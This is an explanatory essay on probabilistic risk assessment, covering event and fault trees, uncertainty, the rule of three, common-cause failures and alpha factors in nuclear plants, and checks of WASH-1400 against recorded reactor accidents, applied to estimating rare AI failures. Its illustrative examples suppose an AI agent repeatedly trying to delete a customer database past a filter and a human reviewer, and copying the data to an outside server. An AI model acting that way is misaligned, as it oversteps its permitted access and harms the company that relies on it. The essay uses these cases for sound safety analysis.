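# Estimating the probability of rare AI failures when inputs and failure modes are poorly known

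## What a risk estimate contains and where uncertainty enters

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will fail badly, and how much harm will follow, when such failures are too rare to count. Analysts list the ways an accident could unfold, then estimate the probability and consequences of each. The approach became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), and industries such as nuclear power and chemical manufacturing also use it. Researchers now want to apply it to AI systems, mainly to estimate tail risk, the probability of rare outcomes that cause very large harm.

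Whether a failure counts as rare depends on how heavily people use the system. Suppose each query to a language model independently has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer. In the first million queries after release, the model will give one such answer on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63% (one minus the roughly 1/e chance that every answer is safe). A developer who tests the model on 3,000 queries before release has only a 0.3% chance of seeing the failure. Because the test will almost certainly produce no failures, the developer can't estimate the failure rate by counting them and has to use other evidence.

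### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that "risk" can loosely mean just the probability that a system fails in a given period. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a broader definition, in which a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

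Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it gives the same result for a guaranteed loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives, which hardly anyone would call the same risk. They preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of that much or more. The analyst builds it by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Tail risk is the far right-hand end of this curve.

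Analysts use two kinds of diagram to produce the scenarios and their probabilities. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 study of American reactors was the first to use both on a large scale.

An event tree runs forward from an initial problem and branches at each safeguard. In an example with made-up numbers, an AI agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) tries to delete a company's customer database 20 times a year. An automatic filter misses 1 attempt in 100. A human reviewer fails to stop 1 in 10 of the attempts that pass the filter. When a deletion goes through, the backup fails 1 time in 20.

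| Scenario | Calculation | Times per year | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter blocks the command | 20 × 0.99 | 19.8 | None |
| Filter misses, reviewer stops it | 20 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.18 | A short delay |
| Both miss, backup works | 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.019 | A day's work lost |
| Both miss, backup fails | 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.001 | Data lost for good |

Permanent loss comes out at once in 1,000 years, and deletion of any kind at once in 50 years.

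A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes. Suppose the filter consists of two classifiers, either of which can block a command. The filter fails if its server is down (probability 0.002) OR if the first classifier misses the command (0.1) AND the second misses it too (0.08). The AND gate multiplies the two miss probabilities, giving 0.008. The OR gate adds the server's 0.002, giving approximately the 0.01 used in the event tree. The smallest combinations of faults sufficient to cause the failure are called minimal cut sets. This tree has two, the server outage alone and the two classifier misses together.

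The weak point is the multiplication at the AND gate, which assumes that the second classifier is no more likely to miss a command when the first has missed it. If both learned from the same data, and the first misses everything that the second misses, the probability at the AND gate rises to 0.08 and permanent losses become about eight times as frequent. Nuclear engineers have built separate models for such common-cause failures, in which two or more safeguards fail from one shared cause.

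### Kinds of uncertainty

The figure of 0.001 a year combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, and because of it even an analyst who knew every rate exactly couldn't predict the year in which the data will disappear. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the rates exactly, and more evidence reduces it.

Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what one would measure by repeating the same course of action many times, and "probability" to express a state of knowledge. Their example is a man who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would say that reaching into it isn't risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would say it is. In their fuller definition of risk, the analyst states a probability distribution over each frequency, which allows claims such as "we are 90% confident that permanent loss happens no more than once in 200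 years".

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a manual from the US nuclear regulator, split epistemic uncertainty into three parts:

- **Parameter uncertainty** is doubt about the numbers. Does the filter miss 1% of commands or 3%?
- **Model uncertainty** is doubt about the structure and assumptions. In a reactor, it may be unclear whether an accident calls for one working pump or two, and the answer changes the gates of the fault tree. The independence of the two classifiers is an assumption of this sort.
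- **Completeness uncertainty** is doubt about whether scenarios are missing. An agent that copies the customer database to a stranger's server appears nowhere in the table above.

Some of these uncertainties are much easier to handle than others. Analysts represent parameter uncertainty with probability distributions, using mature methods. For model uncertainty, they usually pick one model and check how much the result changes under plausible alternatives. They can also run several models and weight them by credibility, but Drouin and colleagues describe that as untypical. Analysts can bound the risk from scenarios that they know they have left out. According to the manual, no analysis can address failure modes (the particular ways in which a system can fail) that nobody has thought of, and plants must rely on layered defences, safety margins and monitoring.

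Kaplan and Garrick were more hopeful and proposed adding a line called "other" to the scenario list. The fact that nothing on that line has happened yet is evidence, and Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) can turn it into a distribution for the frequency of unlisted accidents. But how tightly the record limits that frequency depends on its length, so a month of using a new AI model without an unlisted accident is much weaker evidence than a thousand reactor-years without one. The record also doesn't show how much damage such an accident would do.

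### Carrying a poorly known input through the model

Analysts usually carry parameter uncertainty through to the result with Monte Carlo sampling. They give each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the accident frequency, records it, and repeats the process with new draws. After enough rounds, the recorded results approximate the distribution of the accident frequency. The sampling error in their mean shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

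If the failure rates of two identical pumps come from the same records, the computer must use the same draw for both, because records that understate one rate also understate the other. This rule is easy to break, and Drouin and colleagues warn that separate draws make the mean too low. When an accident requires both pumps to fail, and each fails with probability p, the mean should be the average of p². Separate draws instead give the square of the average p, which is smaller. The pumps may fail independently, but the analyst's uncertainty about p applies to both, so this correction is needed in addition to any allowance for common-cause failure.

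For rates that could be wrong by large factors, analysts often use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper, set out its arithmetic. The error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the error factor is exp(1.645σ) and the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2). With a median of one in a million, this gives:

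| Error factor | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean | Mean ÷ median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.33 to 3 in a million | 1.25 in a million | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 to 10 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 to 100 in a million | 50 in a million | 50 |

The mean rises because the errors are symmetric only as ratios, so a rate 100 times too high raises the average far more than a rate 100 times too low reduces it. At an error factor of 10, the two-pump mistake above already understates the mean about sevenfold.

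The mean failure rate determines the expected number of failures. Over a million queries, going from an exactly known rate to an error factor of 100 raises that number from 1 to 50, but the chance of at least one failure falls slightly, from 63% to about 57%. The true rate is usually well below the mean, which lies near the 92nd percentile of the distribution. The added expected harm comes from the small chance that the model fails far more often than anyone thought.

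All of this assumes that the median stays fixed as the error factor grows. Britton and colleagues show that if the mean is fixed instead, at 50 failures per million hours, raising the error factor from 3 to 9 lowers the median from 40 to about 20, so greater uncertainty makes the component look safer. They say aerospace analysts typically fix the mean, often without a strong reason, and they recommend treating a supplied estimate as the median.

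They also report that experts are overconfident: when they try to name the 5th and 95th percentiles, they tend to give something closer to the 25th and 75th. If that is right, an expert who gives an error factor of 10 should have given about 275, and correcting it raises the mean roughly a hundredfold. This is a large correction to base on one psychological tendency, but for tail risks it can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

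### The rule of three

What can a developer conclude from a test with no failures? If each query fails with probability p, and the queries are independent, the chance of no failures in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended using the rule for samples of more than 30 patients when surgeons have not yet seen a particular disaster in their own operations.

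A run of 3,000 queries without a failure therefore supports an upper bound of one in 1,000, a thousand times the true rate in the opening example. To support a bound of one in a million, the developer needs three million queries without a failure. A model whose true rate is exactly one in a million would pass that test only 5% of the time.

The rule needs two conditions, and AI tests can easily break both.

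The trials must be independent. If the 3,000 queries are 100 rewordings each of 30 questions, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, the developer has run about 30 trials and the bound is about 10%.

The trials must also be drawn from the input distribution, which is how often each kind of input reaches the system in use. Suppose the one-in-a-million failure arises because one query in 10,000 concerns a certain topic and the model fails on 1% of those. Even a test of 3,000 queries drawn from this distribution has a 74% chance of including none on the topic. If the model later attracts more users who ask about the topic, and the topic rises to one query in 100, the failure rate rises a hundredfold even though the model hasn't changed. The failure rate therefore depends on the users as well as the model, and some users will deliberately search for the failure.

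*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 3/n as a cautious estimate in later calculations can be misleading. For example, if one model had no failures in 3,000 test queries and another had none in 300,000, the first would look a hundred times more dangerous only because it was tested less. The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate that uses everything already known about the event. Starting from "no opinion" still requires a choice, because there are several ways to express it. After 3,000 queries without a failure, two standard ones give average failure rates of about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000.

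### Why AI systems strain these tools

A pump's failure rate comes from the records of many similar pumps. Even for a new type of reactor, Drouin and colleagues suggest borrowing data from comparable equipment elsewhere and filling the gaps with expert judgement. A language model has no parts with failure rates of their own, so a fault tree must treat the model as a single component.

Classical PRA also assumes that analysts can name most failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models, which have open-ended uses, opaque reasoning, and errors that can look like correct answers. Developers also keep changing the models. The test record starts over with each new version unless someone can show that the old results still apply, and that claim introduces model uncertainty.

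None of this makes an estimate impossible, but it does make the number alone a poor guide to how far anyone should trust it. Four questions help to judge an estimate, whether it concerns a reactor or a chatbot:

1. Where did the inputs come from?
2. How did the analysts treat failures with a shared cause?
3. What did they do about errors in their own model, including missing scenarios?
4. How did the estimate compare with what actually happened?

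## Backup equipment in nuclear plants that fails together

The problem of the AND gate is common in nuclear plants. A reactor typically has two or more pumps for the same safety task, so that one can take over when another fails. If each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million. Real pairs fail together much more often. Analysts estimate how much more often using a database of shared failures at American plants, which Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

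### Causes, coupling factors and groups

A shared failure needs a cause and a way for that cause to reach more than one component. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, repeat an NRC example about a pump that fails because of high humidity. A maintenance crew had sealed the pump's control cabinet badly, and a steam leak later made the room humid. If the backup pump is in the same room and the same crew closed its cabinet, it will probably fail too. The room and the crew are coupling factors, which are things components have in common that expose them to the same cause.

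Failure reports often don't identify the root cause, the basic reason for the failure. The database usually lists the proximate cause, which in this example is the humidity.

Analysts put components that could easily fail from the same cause into a common-cause component group. The American standard for PRA requires them to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. But according to the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, no guidance explains how to weigh these factors. For example, it is unclear whether two generators belong in the same group if they share a room and a maintenance crew but come from different manufacturers. The NRC's modelers have relied on their own experience and on whatever the plant's owner has published.

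The choice of groups can raise or lower the estimate. The models for one two-reactor site sorted its five diesel generators into seven overlapping groups, which could count the same shared failure more than once. The NRC proposes a single group in each reactor's model. Groups normally include only components from one system, so the models have no term for similar valves in two different systems failing together, and the NRC acknowledges that this underestimates the risk. When a grouping is doubtful, the NRC advises recalculating with a different one to see how much the answer changes.

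Different types of equipment can still fail together. In 1998, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed on both a motor-driven and a turbine-driven pump at one plant, and the two pumps used similar packing. Even so, the NRC recommends leaving such failures out of the numerical model, because it has so little data on them that an estimate would add more uncertainty than information.

### From counts of failures to a probability

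The beta factor model is the simplest way to put shared failures into a fault tree. Let Q be the total probability that a pump fails when someone tries to start it, and let β be the fraction of Q that comes from shared causes. For a pair of pumps:

P(both fail) = [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

The squared term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. The other term covers a single cause that disables both pumps.

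For groups of three or more, the beta factor model is too crude, because it treats every shared cause as disabling the whole group. The alpha factor model, which the NRC uses, distinguishes failures by size. In a group of m components, αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of recorded events with k failures. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, give the formula that turns these fractions into probabilities, which comes from a 1998 NRC guide. If crews test the components at different times (staggered testing), the probability that one cause disables a particular set of k components is

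Qₖ = αₖQ / C(m − 1, k − 1)

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of size k to which any given component belongs.

In a made-up record of 1,000 failure events for a set of three pumps, 980 involved one pump, 15 involved two and 5 involved all three. If each pump's failure probability Q is 1 in 1,000, the probability that all three fail is about 5 in a million, nearly all of it from the α₃ term. If the pumps failed independently, it would be one in a billion. The beta factor model treats both kinds of shared failure (2% of the total) as failures of all three pumps, so it gives 20 in a million, which is four times too high.

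For real pumps, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report an α₂ of 0.0107 for two motor-driven pumps failing to start. So roughly one failure event in 93 involves both pumps. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts:

| Term | Calculation | Per million demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate failures that coincide | (0.9893 × 0.001)² | 0.98 |
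| One shared cause | 0.0107 × 0.001 | 10.7 |
| Total | | 11.7 |

The total is about twelve times the independent figure, even though almost 99% of failure events involve only one pump.

This multiplier grows as the individual components become more reliable, so an analyst can't apply it unchanged to other equipment. If better maintenance made each pump ten times more reliable and α₂ stayed the same, the pair would fail together about once in a million demands. Assuming independence would give once in 100 million, so the multiplier would be over 100.

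The test schedule also matters. Under staggered testing, suppose crews carry out T tests of one pump at a time and check the other pump whenever one fails. They find n₁ single failures and n₂ shared ones, so Q is (n₁ + n₂)/T and the probability of a shared failure is n₂/T. Dividing one by the other gives α₂. If crews instead test both pumps together in N sessions, each shared event adds two failures to the 2N pump tests. Q is then (n₁ + 2n₂)/2N, the probability of a shared failure is n₂/N, and the formula becomes

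Q₂ = 2α₂Q / (α₁ + 2α₂)

This gives 21 in a million for the shared term and about 22 in a million for the total. An analyst who applies the wrong formula to the same records therefore gets an answer that is off by a factor of almost two.

### When one pump has already failed

Suppose a crew finds that pump A won't start, and nobody knows why. How likely is pump B to fail? Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, who work for a company that makes risk software, describe three ways to treat this. With the pump figures above and staggered testing, they give very different answers:

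| What the analyst assumes | Chance that pump B fails |
| --- | --- |
| A's fault has nothing to do with B | 0.1% |
| A's fault may have a shared cause | 1.2% |
| A's fault has certainly disabled B | 100% |

Bäckström and colleagues favour the middle treatment when a plant can't rule out a shared cause. They warn that this can raise the estimated risk enough to stop the plant from operating. If the crew then tests pump B successfully, the operator can return to the lowest figure in their software.

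The middle figure averages over every kind of cause, but after an investigation the plant's staff may know which kind caused the failure. Power companies objected to the average for this reason. The NRC uses these calculations to grade how serious a company's lapse was, and the companies argued that a maintenance lapse shouldn't count against them as though it might have been a design error. In response, researchers developed causal alpha factors, with a separate α for each of five groups of causes.

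For motor-driven pumps failing to start, Ma, Zhang and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.0347 for environmental causes, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0152 for design errors. All three are above the overall figure of 0.0107, which is an average weighted by how many failures each cause produces and is brought down by the remaining groups (internal faults and "other"). If damp disabled pump A, the chance of a shared failure is therefore about three times the overall figure. For some other equipment, the environmental factor is up to 16 times the overall one.

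### Coding unclear events

The accuracy of an alpha factor depends on the accuracy of the counts used to calculate it. According to the NRC, laboratory staff search failure reports for events that belong in the database and enter them by hand. Many reports are ambiguous. For example, one pump might fail to start, and an inspector might find the same worn part in the other pump, which hasn't failed yet.

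Analysts deal with this by giving each event an impact vector, a list of probabilities for how many components failed or would have failed. If they think the worn pump had a 20% chance of also failing on demand, the event adds 0.8 to n₁ and 0.2 to n₂. When a component type has only a handful of shared failures on record, a few such judgements can noticeably change α₂.

The database also mixes groups of different sizes. When two pumps in a group of four fail, an analyst who needs figures for a group of two can consider the six possible pairs. Both members failed in one pair, one member failed in four pairs, and neither failed in the last. The event therefore counts as 1/6 of a double failure and 4/6 of a single one. Going from small groups to large ones is harder, because if a cause disabled both pumps at a two-pump plant, the record alone doesn't show whether it would have disabled two, three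 or four pumps at a larger plant.

Because the counts are small, analysts combine them with a prior, a starting distribution built from a wider set of equipment. Wishart and colleagues cite a prior mean of 0.0205 for α₂ across all causes. Suppose, for illustration, that this prior counts as much as 100 recorded failures, 2.05 of them shared. A component type with ten recorded failures, none shared, then gets an estimate of 2.05/110, or 0.019, which comes almost entirely from the prior. A type with 1,000 recorded failures, five of them shared, gets 7.05/1,100, or 0.0064, which mostly reflects its own record.

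The prior the NRC describes uses events from 1997 to 2015, and the update uses events from 2006 to 2020. The ten years of events from 2006 to 2015 count twice, so the resulting distributions are probably somewhat narrower than they should be.

### How far the factors move

Pumps, valves and generators fail in different ways, so a single prior for all of them is hard to defend. Ma, Zhang and colleagues compared a single prior with separate priors for each type. With separate priors, the final alpha factors for pumps, generators and miscellaneous equipment were 10–70% lower. The changes for valves ranged from a 20% fall to a doubling. For the pair of pumps above, a 10–70% fall in α₂ would put the total between 4 and 11 in a million. That change is small next to the twelvefold error from assuming independence.

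Estimates are less reliable when the data are split by cause. Wishart and colleagues, who work for the power industry's research institute EPRI and the reactor company Westinghouse, found that about a quarter of the causal alpha factors have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. They would treat any alpha factor with an error factor above 20 as undetermined, and ask experts for an estimate only if one is needed. Their employers have an interest in how the NRC grades plants, but the objection is sound regardless, because an alpha factor can't exceed 1, and with an error factor of 10,000 the records barely constrain its value.

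The cause labels are also unreliable. The database allows only one cause per failure, but the humid room resulted from both a bad seal and a steam leak. One shared event is labeled a manufacturing error, while one of the three individual failures in it is labeled wear. The cause is listed as unknown for 2 shared events and 437.6 independent ones. This may be because faults with unknown causes are rarely shared, or, as Wishart and colleagues suggest, because analysts work harder to find the cause when several components fail at once.

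Their most interesting objection concerns extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking the intake for cooling water. Here α₂ is 0.219, about ten times the general prior. But the same debris can force the reactor to shut down, which is when the cooling equipment has to work. With an alpha factor, the modelled failure is equally likely after any kind of shutdown, which understates the risk when debris caused the shutdown. Wishart and colleagues want analysts to model these failures as consequences of the event, as they already do for fires, earthquakes and floods (the tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 is the best-known case).

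I don't see a good argument against them on this point.

 

Ma, Zhang and colleagues currently also rank the causal factors below factors with separate priors for each component type, and they plan to use the component-specific factors in the next update.

### Fewer failures to learn from

The database is running short of events:

| Period | Shared failures per year | Of these, complete failures of the group |
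| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The decline in shared failures is presumably good for safety, but it makes the alpha factors harder to estimate. An alpha factor is a ratio, so it doesn't necessarily fall when shared failures do. If single failures become rarer at the same pace, the alpha factor stays the same and its uncertainty grows.

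Some of the remaining events may not be failures. Wishart and colleagues count 164 shared events from 2006 to 2020. In 53 of them, instrument settings had drifted outside the permitted range, often without stopping anything from working.

The laboratory re-estimates the factors every five years from the latest 15 years of data. It planned the next update for 2026, using data from 2011–2025. If shared failures continued at the 2017–2020 rate, that window would contain roughly 90 of them across all types of equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues think the method itself may need replacing.

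The shortage also makes the estimates hard to check against events. A fair test would fit the factors to one period and compare them with failures in the next, but the 13 shared failures recorded in 2017–2020 are too few to show whether the factor for any one kind of pump was right.

### Two pumps, one uncertain rate

The pump calculations so far treat Q as exactly known. When Q is uncertain, the analyst needs the earlier correction for two pumps that share one uncertain rate. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation.

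For a lognormal rate p with median M, the mean of p is M × exp(σ²/2) and the mean of p² is M² × exp(2σ²). The correction is the mean of p² divided by the square of the mean of p, which equals exp(σ²). It is 1.6 for an error factor of 3 and 7.1 for an error factor of 10. For three pumps the correction is exp(3σ²), which is more than 300 at an error factor of 10.

This effect matters less once the model includes shared causes. If Q has a mean of 1 in 1,000 and an error factor of 10, the term for separate failures rises from about 1 to about 7 in a million. The shared-cause term contains Q only once, so it stays at 10.7 in a million as long as uncertainty in α₂ is unrelated to uncertainty in Q. The total rises from 11.7 to about 17.6 in a million, an increase of about 50%.

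The correction has the largest effect where the model has no term for shared causes of failure, as with similar valves in different systems. Better records would make the correction smaller, but one steam leak could still disable two pumps.

### What the method needs

Pumps suit this method unusually well because engineers can identify which pumps back each other up, and the pumps in a group are similar enough to share one failure rate, as the standard formulas require. The two classifiers in the earlier example would not meet this requirement because their miss rates differ (10% and 8%).

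Plants also start their pumps on a schedule, so analysts know how many attempts were made as well as how many failed. They can calculate α from failure reports alone, but they need the number of attempts to calculate Q, which they multiply by α.

Finally, this approach requires data on past failures of the same kind, which aren't always available even within nuclear power. Many plants keep an extra diesel generator for a total loss of power, but the NRC has no alpha factors for groups of these generators, so its analysts use generic ones from other equipment.

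## Reactor core damage: predicted and recorded frequencies

Nuclear analysts combine figures like those for the pumps to estimate how often to expect core damage in a reactor. In core damage, the fuel overheats so badly that dangerous amounts of radioactive material could escape from it. Analysts have published such estimates since the 1970s, and the world's reactors have now run long enough to check them.

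### The first estimates

The earliest estimates used the AND gate with no allowance for common-cause failures. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that General Electric claimed in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year, because three subsystems would all have to fail and each would do so only once in 100 years. Around the same time, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated the chance at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10¹⁶ a year. At 1 in 10¹⁶, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history, the AEC blamed the poor result on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

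In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a much larger attempt. His team of more than 50 people spent three years on the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. They drew event trees and fault trees for two reactors, Surry and Peach Bottom, and added up the frequencies of all the sequences that ended in a molten core. They expected one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), or one every 200 years across the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980.

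Many of the inputs came from outside nuclear power. The rates for pipe breaks, for example, came partly from oil refineries and chemical plants. Where the team had no data on valves failing open, they used the rate at which valves leak, which is presumably much higher. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) reviewed a draft and thought that choices like these made the estimated core-melt frequency substantially too high. But they also noticed that the team had used medians where they should have used means, which lowered the estimated frequencies of accident sequences by a factor of about two.

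The team found it significant that about 200 reactor-years had passed without a core melt. By the rule of three, this record only supports an upper bound of 1 in 67 per reactor-year, which is 300 times their own estimate.

### Bounding common-mode failures

Rasmussen's team didn't have today's database of shared failures, so they put bounds on the probability of what they called common-mode failures. For two safeguards, the lower bound assumes independent failures, and the upper bound assumes that anything that disables the more reliable one also disables the other. The team took the geometric mean of the bounds, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. For two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 attempts, the bounds are 1 and 1,000 in a million, and their geometric mean is 32 in a million. The alpha factors in the previous section gave 11.7 in a million.

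The AEC staff criticised one such calculation, for a backup water supply with three parallel lines. The team estimated a 1 in 100 chance per line that a crew would leave the valves closed after its monthly test. The probability of this happening on all three lines would be one in a million if the mistakes were independent and 1 in 100 if they were completely dependent. The team took the geometric mean, 1 in 10,000, and multiplied it by one third because inspectors might notice the closed valves. This gave the draft's figure of about 3 in 100,000.

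The staff preferred 1 in 100,000. They thought a crew that had made the mistake once might have a 1 in 10 chance of repeating it on the next line, which was nearly identical. But the third line had a steam-driven pump and a different test procedure, so they put the chance there back at 1 in 100. They used facts about the equipment that are left out of the geometric mean. With three lines, the bounds are a factor of 10,000 apart, and no evidence supports the midpoint over any other value between them.

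The staff's more serious objection was that the team had allowed for rates of random failure rising together, but had left out design and manufacturing errors that disable every copy of a component at once. Such failures had already occurred in the systems that shut reactors down. The staff believed the calculated failure probability was too low for these highly reliable systems.

### The Lewis review

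Members of Congress complained that the study's executive summary made the results look more certain than they were. The NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Bartel records that the panel, which reported in September 1978, praised the fault trees and wanted regulators to use the method more widely, but found that the study's team hadn't properly accounted for earthquakes, fires and human error. The team had also considered only reactors running at full power. A French study later found that core damage could be about as frequent during shutdown and low-power operation as at full power.

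Lewis explained the panel's main finding in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. The panel had no reason to think that Rasmussen's team had estimated the risk too high or too low, but was sure that the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty in their conclusions".

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by Science Applications, Inc. for the power industry's research institute, estimated that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. It also estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The industry's consultants therefore agreed with Lewis that the stated range was far too narrow, but disagreed about whether anyone could tell the direction of the error.

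In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of Rasmussen's study. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks of cooling water mattered more than engineers had assumed, and this accident began with a small leak through a valve that had stuck open. Operators then misread their instruments and switched off pumps they needed, a sequence the team hadn't identified. The team had also modelled a reactor from a different manufacturer. The accident supported their general account of how cores melt, but a single event provided little evidence of how often they melt.

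### Counting accidents

Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors up to the end of 2012, in 15,247 reactor-years. Two happened at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). That is a rate of about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The NRC's target for PRA estimates is less than one per 10,000 reactor-years.

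Could this be bad luck? If accidents are independent and occur at an average rate of λ per reactor-year, the expected number in T reactor-years is μ = λT, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly n accidents:

P(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!

At a rate of one in 10,000, μ is 1.52. The chance of seeing eight or more accidents is one minus the sum of the probabilities for zero to seven, or about 1 in 5,300. At the WASH-1400 rate, μ is 0.76 and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 700,000.

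This calculation treats the three accidents at Fukushima as independent, although one tsunami caused all of them. Raju defends counting them separately because each of the three reactors also contributes to the total of reactor-years. He is right about the average rate, but the Poisson formula needs independent events, so for this test it is better to count Fukushima once. Six events is still far more than expected. The result depends even more on which accidents count:

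| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raju's list, Fukushima as three | 8 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Raju's list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 3 | 20% | 4% |
| United States only (3,840 reactor-years) | 1 | 32% | 17% |

The third row keeps only accidents rated 5 or higher on the seven-level international scale. This excludes the accident at Greifswald and both accidents at Saint-Laurent, where only part of the fuel melted (50 kg in 1969). Both definitions are defensible, but an analyst has to use the same one for the prediction and the record. PRA studies have used end points ranging from the start of fuel damage to a full melt. A partial melt counts if the prediction was for core damage, but may not if it was for the melting of most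 of the core.

WASH-1400 concerned American reactors, so the American row is the fairest test of it. That row doesn't contradict the study, but it fits the industry's correction less well. Dividing the study's figure by 12 gives about one accident in 240,000 reactor-years, and at that rate the chance of at least one American accident would have been about 1.6%.

With Fukushima counted once, Raju's list gives a rate about eight times the WASH-1400 figure. If that figure is a median with an error factor of 3, the recorded rate lies at about the 99.9th percentile of the distribution. With an error factor of 10, it lies at about the 93rd, which is high but not very surprising. Whether the study looks refuted or only somewhat low therefore depends on whether one accepts Lewis's criticism of its uncertainty range.

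### Old reactors, new reactors and averages

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, give the NRC's reply to such comparisons. They list published estimates based on worldwide accidents, which range from one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500. They argue that these estimates all treat reactors as if they had the same design and operating conditions. But the Chernobyl reactor was very different from American ones, and American plants changed a great deal after Three Mile Island. The owners' own estimates for 61 American reactors range from 4 to 100 in a million per year.

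Differences between reactors are a good reason not to apply the worldwide accident rate to a particular plant, but that rate can still be used to test a claim about the average. If reactors have different accident rates, the total number of accidents still follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean is the sum of the numbers expected at each reactor. Six separate accidents are therefore strong evidence that the world's reactors, taken together over the whole period, didn't meet the American target. Nobody had done PRAs for all of them, though, so the accidents show that many reactors were too dangerous, but not that any particular PRA was wrong.

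The argument about improvement over time is harder to test. By Raju's figures, the industry accumulated about 10,200 reactor-years between 1989 and the end of 2012, and Fukushima was the only accident site on his list in that period. If accidents occurred at a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in the period would be 64%. But the period starts just after an accident, which favours the argument, and ends soon after another.

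Estimates for American plants have fallen since the mid-1990s, when studies that included fires and earthquakes implied about one core-damage accident a year per 10,000 reactors. The average is now about half that, which Siu and colleagues attribute partly to changes at the plants and partly to better models. It matches the WASH-1400 figure, but they call this largely a coincidence because Rasmussen's team gave no numbers for fires and earthquakes. The mid-1990s figure suggests that the WASH-1400 estimate should have been at least twice as high for the plants of its day, unless the later studies were too pessimistic.

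Raju mainly challenges the much lower figures that companies quoted for new reactors, about 1 to 7 core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years. He starts with a flat prior (every rate equally likely) and updates it on the accident record. For the French company Areva's design, he finds that the probability of the true rate being as low as claimed is about 5 in 10²⁴. When he assumes that accident rates fall exponentially as the industry gains experience, the probability is still only about 3 in 10¹⁶.

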